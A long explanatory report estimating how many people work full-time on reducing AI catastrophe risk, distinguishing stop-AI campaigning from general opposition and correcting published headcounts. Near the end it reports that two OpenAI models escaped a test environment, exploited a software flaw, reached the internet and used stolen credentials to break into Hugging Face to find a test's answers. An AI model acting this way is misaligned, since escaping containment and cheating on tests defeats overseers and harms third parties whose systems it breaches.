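# How many people work or give heavily to stop dangerous AI, and who they are

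## Who counts as working to stop AI?

AI-risk work is paid or full-time unpaid work to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The people who do it include computer scientists, lawyers, lobbyists, civil servants and street campaigners, and they share a worry that humans could lose control of AI. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Engineers train such systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so nobody can be sure what aims a trained system will end up pursuing. If a system more capable than its makers pursued the wrong aims, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and the result could be mass death or a permanent loss of human power. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed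 in May 2023, ranks extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

Some people who worry that AI could cause human extinction try to make it safe while companies keep building it, and others want companies to stop. A much larger third group opposes AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### From small institutes to street marches

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists groups working on AI safety. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014, later organised the best-known open letters. By McAleese's count, the number of technical researchers grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that.

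The argument reached the general public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of researchers signed it, but no pause followed. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that did not call for stopping anything, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Many researchers in AI ethics, which studies the social effects of AI systems, objected to both texts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says they felt that the safety advocates had fixated on long-range projections and neglected the social side of the problem.

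Street protest began in 2023. That May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht to demand a pause in the training of more capable general-purpose AI. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In 2024 activists in Oakland, California, formed Stop AI, which wants a ban on artificial general intelligence. Police arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case of Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike in 2025 to demand that Anthropic pause its work until safety rules were in place. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its backers ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Bloomberg reported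 in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at its march past AI companies' offices in London on 28 February 2026, which the organisers believed was the largest protest yet to focus on AI. PauseAI marched again on 21 November, after a surge of support in September. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put that crowd at around 1,000, while the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

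### Three groups that are easy to confuse

Work counts as AI-risk work if its purpose is to reduce the danger from AI, and it can use any method, including laboratory research, drafting treaties, lobbying, and protest. For example, someone who studies how to detect deception in a language model counts if the aim is to keep a future system from escaping control, but not if the aim is only to improve a customer-service chatbot.

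Stop-AI campaigning is the part of AI-risk work in which people ask governments or companies to pause, halt or ban the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. They seldom ask for a permanent stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, for example, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Conditional demands like this still count as stop-AI campaigning because meeting them would require companies to stop what they are doing now.

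General opposition to AI is protest over jobs, copyright, data centres, surveillance or the environment. Pull The Plug, a British campaign that began in late 2025, is a clear example. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its invitation to a London march on 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, invasions of privacy, the taking of copyrighted work and damage to the environment. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight, and does not mention extinction. Some critics of the industry reject the fear of extinction outright. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) calls existential risk "inflated" and argues that talk of catastrophe works as advertising, since a technology that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. Such critics should not be counted as part of the stop-AI campaign, because they deny its central claim.

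The three definitions fit jobs and organisations much better than they fit marches, because attendance alone doesn't show which concerns brought someone there. PauseAI and Pull The Plug organised the February march together, and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes both kinds of marcher. A picture-book artist had spent six hours sewing a flag that accused AI of theft. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was afraid of human extinction, although he doubted that current models were capable of catastrophe. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull The Plug, told Transformer that nobody needed to choose between the two sets of concerns, which may be good political advice but makes marchers harder to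 count.

### Four cases at the boundary

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He kept his job, and he works on AI risk but does not campaign to stop AI.

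He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the day before and accused both it and OpenAI of endangering everyone by racing towards superintelligence. The two men agree about the danger, but that belief isn't enough to count someone here, because half the staff of the frontier companies might then qualify. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from enormous quantities of text. That work makes AI more capable, so by the definition above he did no AI-risk work while he was at the company. Resigning in protest did not by itself make him a campaigner by occupation.

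Some campaigners would exclude Hubinger too. They say that a safety team makes a race that ought to end look respectable, so its members work for the other side. They may be right about the effect, but nobody has settled that question, and a count can't wait for the answer. This report therefore goes by people's purpose, which is easier to establish. Leaving out everyone who works on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would also lower the total by only a tenth, since they make up about 110 of the roughly 1,100 full-time workers in McAleese's September 2025 estimate.

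The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, tells governments what dangers advanced AI poses and what might be done about them. It wanted to hire some of the world's most sought-after specialists to protect the public from those dangers, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). That purpose makes its researchers' work AI-risk work, and McAleese lists 75 of them. But they are civil servants, who must be impartial. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains this as serving governments of different political persuasions equally well and keeping the confidence of ministers. An official would find it hard to reconcile that duty with marching on Downing Street to demand a pause. Some officials may privately want one, but a count based on people's jobs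 won't show that.

A full-time unpaid organiser for PauseAI belongs to both groups. Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive, spent two years as one, mostly building up the French branch. Pay would be a poor test of seriousness in a movement this short of money, and a count based on payrolls would miss such people. Laiba Rehman, a student featured in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, is a less clear case. She has suspended an astrophysics degree at Leicester to write about AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI, and she believes that extinction could come within two years. She counts if the writing and volunteering fill her working week. Someone who only hands out leaflets on Saturdays is a supporter and doesn't count, however strongly they feel.

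The last case is Laura Beth, who moved to Coweta County, Georgia, in 2023 for the open land behind the house. Two years later, a developer proposed building a data centre of more than 4.9 million square feet on that land. She started a Facebook group whose more than 8,000 members have organised petitions and a legal fight (Shah, 2026, *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.*). She objects to losing the countryside around her home, and would presumably object to a warehouse of the same size. She therefore belongs to the general opposition and to neither of the other groups.

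Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counts 833 local groups fighting data centres in 49 US states. They blocked or delayed those 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. Frontier AI runs on data centres, so if the test were effects, these residents might have a better claim to be stopping AI than anyone in PauseAI. They are excluded because the test is purpose, but a resident who took up data-centre fights full-time in order to delay superintelligence would count as doing AI-risk work.

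### What one unit measures

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working week, so two half-time workers make one FTE. FTEs are suited to measuring how much work gets done, but counting them requires guessing how staff divide their time. McAleese counted Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as 25 FTEs. A researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the risks of highly advanced AI, which would make the figure about six.

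Head count is the number of people, whatever their hours. It is never lower than the FTE figure for the same staff, and it is much higher where many people work part-time.

Some groups charge people to join, and others are free. PauseAI's French branch has a little over a hundred paying members. The Coweta County group in Georgia has 8,000 members, who only had to ask to join a Facebook page. That is seven times McAleese's estimate of FTEs worldwide, but FTEs measure work and the group's member count doesn't.

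"Supporter" is an even looser term, which can mean a regular volunteer, a marcher or someone on a mailing list. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch within days in September 2026, but doesn't say what signing up involved. Counts for a single march can also differ. Transformer gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak of the February demonstration, while Pull The Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including people who came only to the discussion afterwards.

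Signatories have agreed to a text, which takes about a minute. The Future of Life Institute's page for its superintelligence statement showed 71,390 signatures at one point, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. McAleese puts PauseAI, probably the best-known organisation that asks for a halt, at 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs). That is more than 3,500 signatures for each full-time post at PauseAI. A campaigner who wants the movement to look strong will quote signatures, while a fundraiser who wants it to look neglected will quote FTEs, and both can be telling the truth. Adding the figures together would count some people more than once, since an organiser at PauseAI is quite likely an FTE, a member, a supporter and a signatory.

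### What "full-time" and "heavily" mean

Here, a full-time worker is someone whose main occupation is AI-risk work and who spends at least 35 hours a week on it, paid or unpaid. Several part-time workers can add up to one full-time equivalent (FTE), so 1,100 FTEs may include fewer than 1,100 full-time workers.

Giving heavily has three levels:

- at least 10% of a year's income before tax;
- at least half of a year's income before tax;
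- most of one's wealth, meaning more than half of everything a person owns after debts.

The thresholds are conventions, and someone who gives 9% is no different in kind from someone who gives 10%. They are percentages rather than dollar amounts because the question is how much people give up. A nurse who earns $60,000 and gives $6,000 passes the first. An investor worth $5 billion who gives $10 million gives 0.2% of that fortune, and passes none of the thresholds unless their income is under $100 million a year. So the people who give heavily need not be the people who pay for most of the work. The third threshold is for founders and early employees of technology companies, whose wealth is in stock and whose salaries may be modest, so that giving half a year's income would be a small sacrifice.

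Only money given to AI-risk work counts towards these shares. A donor who gives a tenth of their income to charity, split evenly between malaria nets and AI safety, has given 5%. The salaries that unpaid organisers forgo do not count as donations, because that would count the organisers twice, as workers and as donors. Pledges count only once they are paid. Money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that people pay into irrevocably and distribute later, counts only when the fund grants it to AI-risk work, because until then it could go to another cause.

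## How many people work full-time on reducing AI risk?

About 2,000 people, counted as full-time equivalents (FTEs), work on reducing AI risk as of December 2026, though the true figure could be as low as 1,400 or as high as 3,000. Nobody has taken a census, and the fullest evidence is two lists that Stephen McAleese compiled in 2022 and 2025. The estimate of 2,000 comes from correcting the 2025 list, allowing for people it misses, and updating the result to December 2026.

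### How McAleese made his counts

McAleese searched for organisations to include in the 2025 count using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him more data. McAleese then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many FTEs worked there on AI safety. He drew on staff pages, LinkedIn, and the organisation's publications and the names on them, but he told a reader that each final figure was "an intuitive guess".

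He kept two lists, one of technical research groups and one of organisations that work on policy, governance and advocacy. In the first version, from September 2025, he counted 620 active FTEs at 68 technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. The later version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many safety researchers post, lists 604 at 67 technical organisations and 500 at 49 non-technical ones. Both totals round to 1,100.

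Most of these organisations are small. Half of the technical entries have five FTEs or fewer, and several are one person. Six organisations make up more than a third of the technical total: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research, which runs research hackathons (30), and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models (29). Misjudging the size of one large organisation can therefore throw McAleese's total off by more than missing several small ones.

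The 2022 count was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. McAleese used much the same method, but he also asked staff at some organisations and gave low, middle and high figures for each. His 300 was higher than any earlier estimate he could find for technical researchers, most of which were between 50 and 200. One reason is that he also went through everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, and added about 80 people who worked independently, in training programmes or in university departments he hadn't listed.

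The 2025 list has no category for independent researchers and includes only a couple of them by name. The technical figure doubles from 300 to 604 even though the second number leaves out most independent researchers, whom the first included, so organisations grew faster than the totals suggest.

The non-technical list has the opposite problem. In 2022 a reader complained that McAleese was counting people who had little to do with AI safety, and he cut several entries. He reduced Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre to 4 FTEs, but three years later he listed it at 25, when one of its own researchers estimated that it had about six relevant staff. His count for the Future of Life Institute rose from 4 to 10, and his count for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, rose from 4 to 20, with another 5 on the technical list. Some of that must be hiring, but a good deal of the non-technical total's growth,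 from 100 to about 500, comes from counting more loosely.

### How fast the number is growing

McAleese found that an exponential curve best fitted the yearly technical totals from 2010 to 2025, with FTEs growing 21% a year and organisations 24%. At 21%, the number of technical FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years.

A straight line fitted the non-technical list well, and he gave its growth as roughly 30% a year. That figure can only be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage falls as the total rises. He also noted that the number of researchers who label themselves with "AI governance" on Google Scholar had risen from 45 in 2022 to more than 300. That supports the idea of rapid growth, although anyone can add the label.

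The 21% figure is less reliable than it looks, because McAleese had no staff numbers for past years. He assumed that every organisation had been its 2025 size since it was founded. His graph therefore shows 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. The curve reflects only when organisations were founded and leaves out their later growth.

McAleese's graph shows about 50 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, but a reader who had been around then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Going from 50 technical FTEs in 2015 to 604 in 2025 takes 28% growth a year, and going from 30 takes 35%, so the fitted rate is probably too low for the past decade. Another reader thought the last points on the graph were starting to flatten. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the graph was missing organisations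 that people would found in the rest of 2025. It may also be missing some that already existed, because a new group takes a while to show up in a web search.

In 2022 he fitted a curve with 28% growth a year, which predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. That was 22% below his first 2025 figure of 620 and 20% below the revised 604. The growth rate held up better than the forecast, which seems to have been too low because the curve started too low. It implies about 230 FTEs in 2022, when his own count was 300, probably because the 80 people outside organisations had no founding date and so were left off the graph. Starting from 300, the same growth rate would have given 629 for 2025. The closeness of that match is partly luck, since the 2025 list leaves out the independents.

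McAleese had used the same rate in March 2024, when a forum user, Vaipan, asked how the often-quoted figure of 400 people had changed. He assumed it had grown 28% a year, which gives about 580 people after the year and a half that had passed. He added that academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the real number could be much higher.

Even with growth of 20 or 30% a year, safety researchers may be a shrinking minority within AI. One reader of the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that work to make AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year.

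### What the list misses and what it overstates

The most important objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, who objected that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organisations rather than the people who work on AI safety. A computer scientist who spends every week trying to make language models behave as intended, but who works in an ordinary university department and doesn't call the work "AI safety", is not in the list. McAleese agreed. He said he was using the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the number working on AI safety, and that he might add an "other" category.

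Counts based on known safety organisations and funders must miss a good many full-time researchers. Of 954 papers on AI safety that two of the largest machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026, only 150 had a verifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. It would be wrong to conclude that five-sixths of full-time researchers are missing. An AI model picked out the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and it will have included some that have little to do with catastrophe. A doctoral student may also write one paper on safety and then move to something else.

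The technical list also has only one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The Berkeley researcher pointed out that McAleese had missed Chinese institutes with "AI safety" in their names, so differences in labeling don't fully explain the omission. Nobody in the discussion estimated the size of the omission.

Readers commenting on the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* also named policy organisations that McAleese had missed. One asked why Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations weren't there, and another thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese said he had never come across the ones this reader named and would work on adding them. The revised non-technical total has four more organisations than the original but only 11 more FTEs, so the new ones are small.

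Some of the entries McAleese did have were wrong. He listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 FTEs, but a researcher there said it had about 18. He also listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, then acknowledged the mistake and replaced both with a single entry of 30.

Readers found the figures for the AI companies surprisingly small, and one believed that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. McAleese had based his figures on the companies' published research agendas and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He acknowledged that the companies had been growing quickly and that his figures could be too low. His method also misses employees who work on safety part of the time, and would miss anyone whose work the company doesn't publish.

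A few entries are too high. The Leverhulme researcher expected McAleese to have overstated other broad institutes too, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, which he lists at 15 FTEs. There is a stronger case that the European AI Office is overstated. It is the joint largest entry on either list, at 50 FTEs, but its staff help enforce an AI law that covers much more than catastrophes. The AI Now Institute (15) works mostly on corporate power and the social effects of AI, so many of its staff don't belong in a count based on purpose.

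One reader tried to estimate how many people McAleese's latest count missed by looking at his earlier revisions. In 2022, McAleese thought fewer than 50 technical researchers had been working in 2016, but by 2025 he thought there had been more than 100. The reader argued that if every recount adds people who were already working at the time, the latest count must be too low as well, perhaps by enough to raise it by 50 to 100%.

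The revisions can't establish an undercount of 50 to 100%, though that figure may still be right because of the academics. In reply to this argument, McAleese said he had found more organisations but had also changed his assumption about the past. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, and in 2025 that it had its full size from the start. This new assumption accounts for much of the revision. The entries with a founding date of 2016 or earlier add up to 108 FTEs, and 45 of those are the safety teams of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, counted at their 2025 size, though neither company can have had a team that large back then.

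### Correcting the total

The errors with a number attached can be fixed one at a time.

| Correction | Change | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| First published count, September 2025 | | 1,109 |
| Apart Research entered once at 30, instead of at 10 and 40 | −20 | 1,089 |
| Technical entries add up to four more than the printed total | +4 | 1,093 |
| Four more non-technical organisations | +11 | 1,104 |
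| Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 instead of 10 | +8 | 1,112 |
| Leverhulme Centre at 6 instead of 25 | −19 | 1,093 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 370 instead of 85 | +285 | 1,378 |

The first three corrections give McAleese's own revised total of 1,104, and the next two nearly cancel each other out. After all five, the total is 16 FTEs lower than the original. Readers spent much of their effort on errors of this kind.

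The company figure comes from a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the total as about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. Two or three of those staff are at xAI, which leaves about 370 at the three companies in the table. It is unclear what Olson counted as safety. The count could include people who remove abusive content or write company policy, few of whom would meet the definition of AI-risk work. If only half of the 370 meet that definition, the corrected total is about 1,190 instead of 1,378.

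These figures have two different dates. The company count is from March 2026 and everything else from September 2025, so they need different amounts of growth to reach December 2026. At 21% a year, the 1,008 FTEs outside the three companies grow for fifteen months:

1,008 × 1.21^1.25 ≈ 1,280

The 370 inside them grow for nine months:

370 × 1.21^0.75 ≈ 430

The total is about 1,700 people. This estimate applies the technical growth rate to everyone because the 30% rate for non-technical work is less reliable.

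The corrected list still omits the people McAleese never entered. A modest allowance for them would be 80 independent researchers, the number he found in 2022, plus 30 missing organisations with five FTEs each, the size of the median technical entry. The figure of 30 is a guess at what a reader meant by "dozens". This allowance adds 230 FTEs in September 2025 and brings the total for December 2026 to about 2,000.

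| Case | Three AI companies, March 2026 | Everyone else, September 2025 | Total, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 185 | 929 | 1,400 |
| Corrected list only | 370 | 1,008 | 1,700 |
| Allowance for missing people | 370 | 1,238 | 2,000 |
| High | 370 | 2,016 | 3,000 |

The low case counts only half of the company staff and a quarter of the listed FTEs at five broad institutions, as the Leverhulme researcher did for the centre. The five are the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The low case makes no allowance for missing people. The high case doubles the number of people outside the three companies, the upper end of the reader's estimate of the undercount.

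The middle estimate of 2,000 is the most reasonable single figure, because the list omits whole categories of people and overstates the numbers at only a few institutions. The low and high estimates, 1,400 and 3,000, come from two sets of assumptions, not from a statistical method. Someone who believed that universities have thousands of full-time safety researchers could defend a number above 3,000.

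Over fifteen months, the choice of growth rate affects the estimate less than the choice of whom to include. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, which is surely too high, given how much the definition loosened. Even that rate would raise the middle case only to about 2,400.

A curve fitted to data up to 2025 doesn't reflect the surge of support that began in September 2026. That month, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He had said just after receiving a Fields Medal that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes joining the institute's scientific advisory panel while still unsure how worried to be. No published count includes the institute yet.

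Still, new institutes take time to hire. Public support can multiply within days, but a supporter can't become a full-time worker until someone funds a salary. A field of 2,000 FTEs that grows by 21% a year gains a little over 30 a month. If that pace had tripled from September to early December, it would have added fewer than 200 extra FTEs, well within the uncertainty about everything else.

### Where "a few thousand" comes from

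Qureshi (2026) gives a higher figure in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimating that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. She wrote the piece in February for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. She cites the 1,100 figure but suspects it is too low because it covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety.

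That isn't strictly true, since neither the European AI Office nor Stanford's institute describes itself that way. But the criticism is sound for universities, and the Berkeley researcher had already made it about them. Qureshi gives no calculation for the higher figure, and nobody seems to have published a new count of organisations in 2026, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

80,000 Hours did publish the method behind an older estimate, which depends heavily on what counts as working on AI risk. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated 400 FTEs, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. He counted only time spent directly on existential risk, which excluded people still training for such work, engineers who build general systems that safety researchers use, and people trying to lower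 the risk indirectly, for instance by preventing wars between great powers.

Using that narrow definition, he made three estimates. From AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, he got 196 technical FTEs and 151 in governance and strategy. From McAleese's 2022 list, which used slightly different categories, he got 267 and 81. The third estimate, adapted from one by Gavin Leech, also included a share of academic computer science and gave 580 and 100.

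He combined the three estimates using their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that one very high estimate couldn't dominate. That gives about 312 technical and 107 other FTEs, or roughly 400 in all.

The estimate that included a search within universities was more than twice the number of technical researchers on McAleese's list. If the same ratio held in 2025, McAleese's 604 would become about 1,300. This supports the high case only somewhat better than the argument from his revisions does, because Hilton put the 90% range for the university method at 125 to 1,848.

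He also estimated that another 800 or so people worked in what he called complementary roles, as support staff at the same organisations. People quote this figure much less often. He based it on the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The total for January 2023 was therefore either 400 or roughly 1,200, depending on whether support staff such as operations managers are counted.

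The definition of AI-risk work used here includes support staff, since a researcher can't do much without someone to run the payroll and find an office. McAleese's list counts them inconsistently. Staff pages usually show everyone, but he tried to guess how many of the people on them worked on safety, and his figures for the AI companies leave out support staff altogether.

If the 1,200 grew by 21% a year from January 2023, it would reach about 2,500 in December 2026. That is between the middle and high cases, and most people would call it "a few thousand". The figure is very uncertain, because the 90% range for the support staff ran from 2 to 2,357.

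Support staff, academics outside safety organisations, and the companies' own safety teams therefore account for much of the gap between 1,100 and "a few thousand", because McAleese counted them only partly or not at all. People in training could widen the gap further, since the fellowship programmes alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Someone on a full-time fellowship counts while it lasts, but a three-month fellowship adds only a quarter of an FTE for the year.

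Hilton spent about two days on his estimate of 400. An earlier version had taken three or four hours and come out at 300. He saw little reason to spend more time, because he thought neither figure would change anyone's mind about whether the problem was neglected. Stopping there was sensible for a careers adviser. Hilton said the increase from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field.

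## Where do the technical researchers work, and do they want AI stopped?

Most technical safety researchers work at AI companies, non-profits, government institutes or universities. Few have publicly asked for AI development to stop. But more than 1,300 AI company employees, including some of the best-known safety researchers, have asked for the means to slow it down later.

### Four kinds of employer

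Safety researchers at frontier AI companies spend most days running experiments on unreleased models, for instance to find out whether a new model cheats on its tasks. Researchers at non-profits such as METR build and run tests of what models can do without supervision, then write up the results. Researchers at government institutes try to get models to do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and tell officials how far they got. University researchers run experiments, often on smaller models that anyone can download, and also write papers and supervise doctoral students.

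| Employer | Kind | Full-time safety researchers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | about 200 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | Company | about 170 | March 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | 50 | September 2025 |
| METR | Non-profit | 31 | September 2025 |
| Apart Research | Non-profit | 30 | September 2025 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | University | 18 | September 2025 |
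| Yaodong Yang's group, Peking University | University | 10 | September 2025 |

The company figures come from Parmy Olson's count for Bloomberg and may include people who aren't researchers. The other figures are McAleese's estimates, with the one for the Berkeley centre corrected. Most of these teams have probably grown since. Universities must employ far more safety researchers than the table shows, because McAleese's list leaves out those in ordinary departments.

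Government teams are small, but governments can delay a model's release. In the summer of 2026, US officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models. OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

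Some outside researchers now do part of their work inside a company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Goodfire is a start-up, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

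### What share of company staff work on safety?

Olson wrote in March 2026 that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to Mentat, she counted about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but did not define a safety role.

Even with a clear definition, the 3.4% figure would be hard to interpret because it compares safety staff with everyone else, including salespeople and lawyers. A company that hires a thousand salespeople lowers its percentage without doing any less safety work. Comparing safety staff with the researchers who make models more capable would be more useful.

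The companies have also grown a lot since March. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to figures from its registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026. If OpenAI meets that target, the two companies will employ about 13,300 people, more than Olson found at all four.

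Anthropic would now need about 180 safety staff to keep them at 3.4% of its workforce, slightly more than Olson's count left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. It may well have hired that many. The estimate of about 2,000 FTEs in the whole field assumes that company safety teams grow by 21% a year, but Anthropic's total staff has grown about eight times as fast. If its safety teams kept pace, the estimate is too low.

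Safety staff can also lose influence without any change in their number. In February 2026, OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In July, its head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive was to take charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

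The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. In both accounts, senior staff handle each subject separately, so the disagreement is partly about whether they still form a team.

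### How people enter the field

Most new researchers come in through fellowships, which usually last a few months and pair a newcomer with an experienced mentor on a research project. MATS is one of the best known. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, the programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026.

Some rejections are due to luck. The most popular fellowships receive thousands of applications for each intake, so reviewers have very little time for each, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Programmes that look alike can also select different kinds of people, so someone MATS turns down may suit another programme very well. Many fellowships also leave places unfilled.

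MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an AI safety organisation. MATS is prestigious, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most. Programmes that are short, remote or admit people with only a mild interest in the subject may do worse. Chris Clay, who collected results from several technical and governance programmes, also found about 80%, but warned that the number might not be reliable.

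The 80% figure is also unlikely to hold for everyone who graduates in 2026, because the field appears to add too few jobs. If 80% of the 2026 fellows went into safety work, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 posts, but at 21% growth the whole field adds only about 400 a year. Some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to a doctorate or take university jobs that the published lists miss, and departures open up some vacancies. But these explanations would have to account for more than a thousand people.

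Employers nevertheless say they can't find the people they need, because they are short of senior researchers and most fellows are junior. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that this shortage makes organisations extremely selective. A new researcher needs someone experienced to choose problems, check results and notice when a project isn't making progress. An organisation without enough mentors can take only the few beginners who need almost no supervision. The training company BlueDot also found a greater need for senior people.

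Research managers are particularly hard to find, although they don't have to be outstanding researchers. A good one can make several junior researchers productive, so one unfilled management post may prevent several junior hires. AI progress is making the shortage worse by shifting demand even more towards senior people. Expanding fellowships would mostly add to the number of juniors waiting for jobs.

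Information security specialists are also scarce. A recent analysis found that AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half of their listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, but very few programmes teach these skills to people entering AI safety.

### Does safety work inside a company help?

The best argument for working at a frontier company is that the most dangerous models are there. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst incidents.

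In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment. They found an unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if the company gives them access, so its own staff have to do most of the work of spotting trouble early.

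Staff can also sometimes get a company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents of this kind, partly in response to employees' concerns, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

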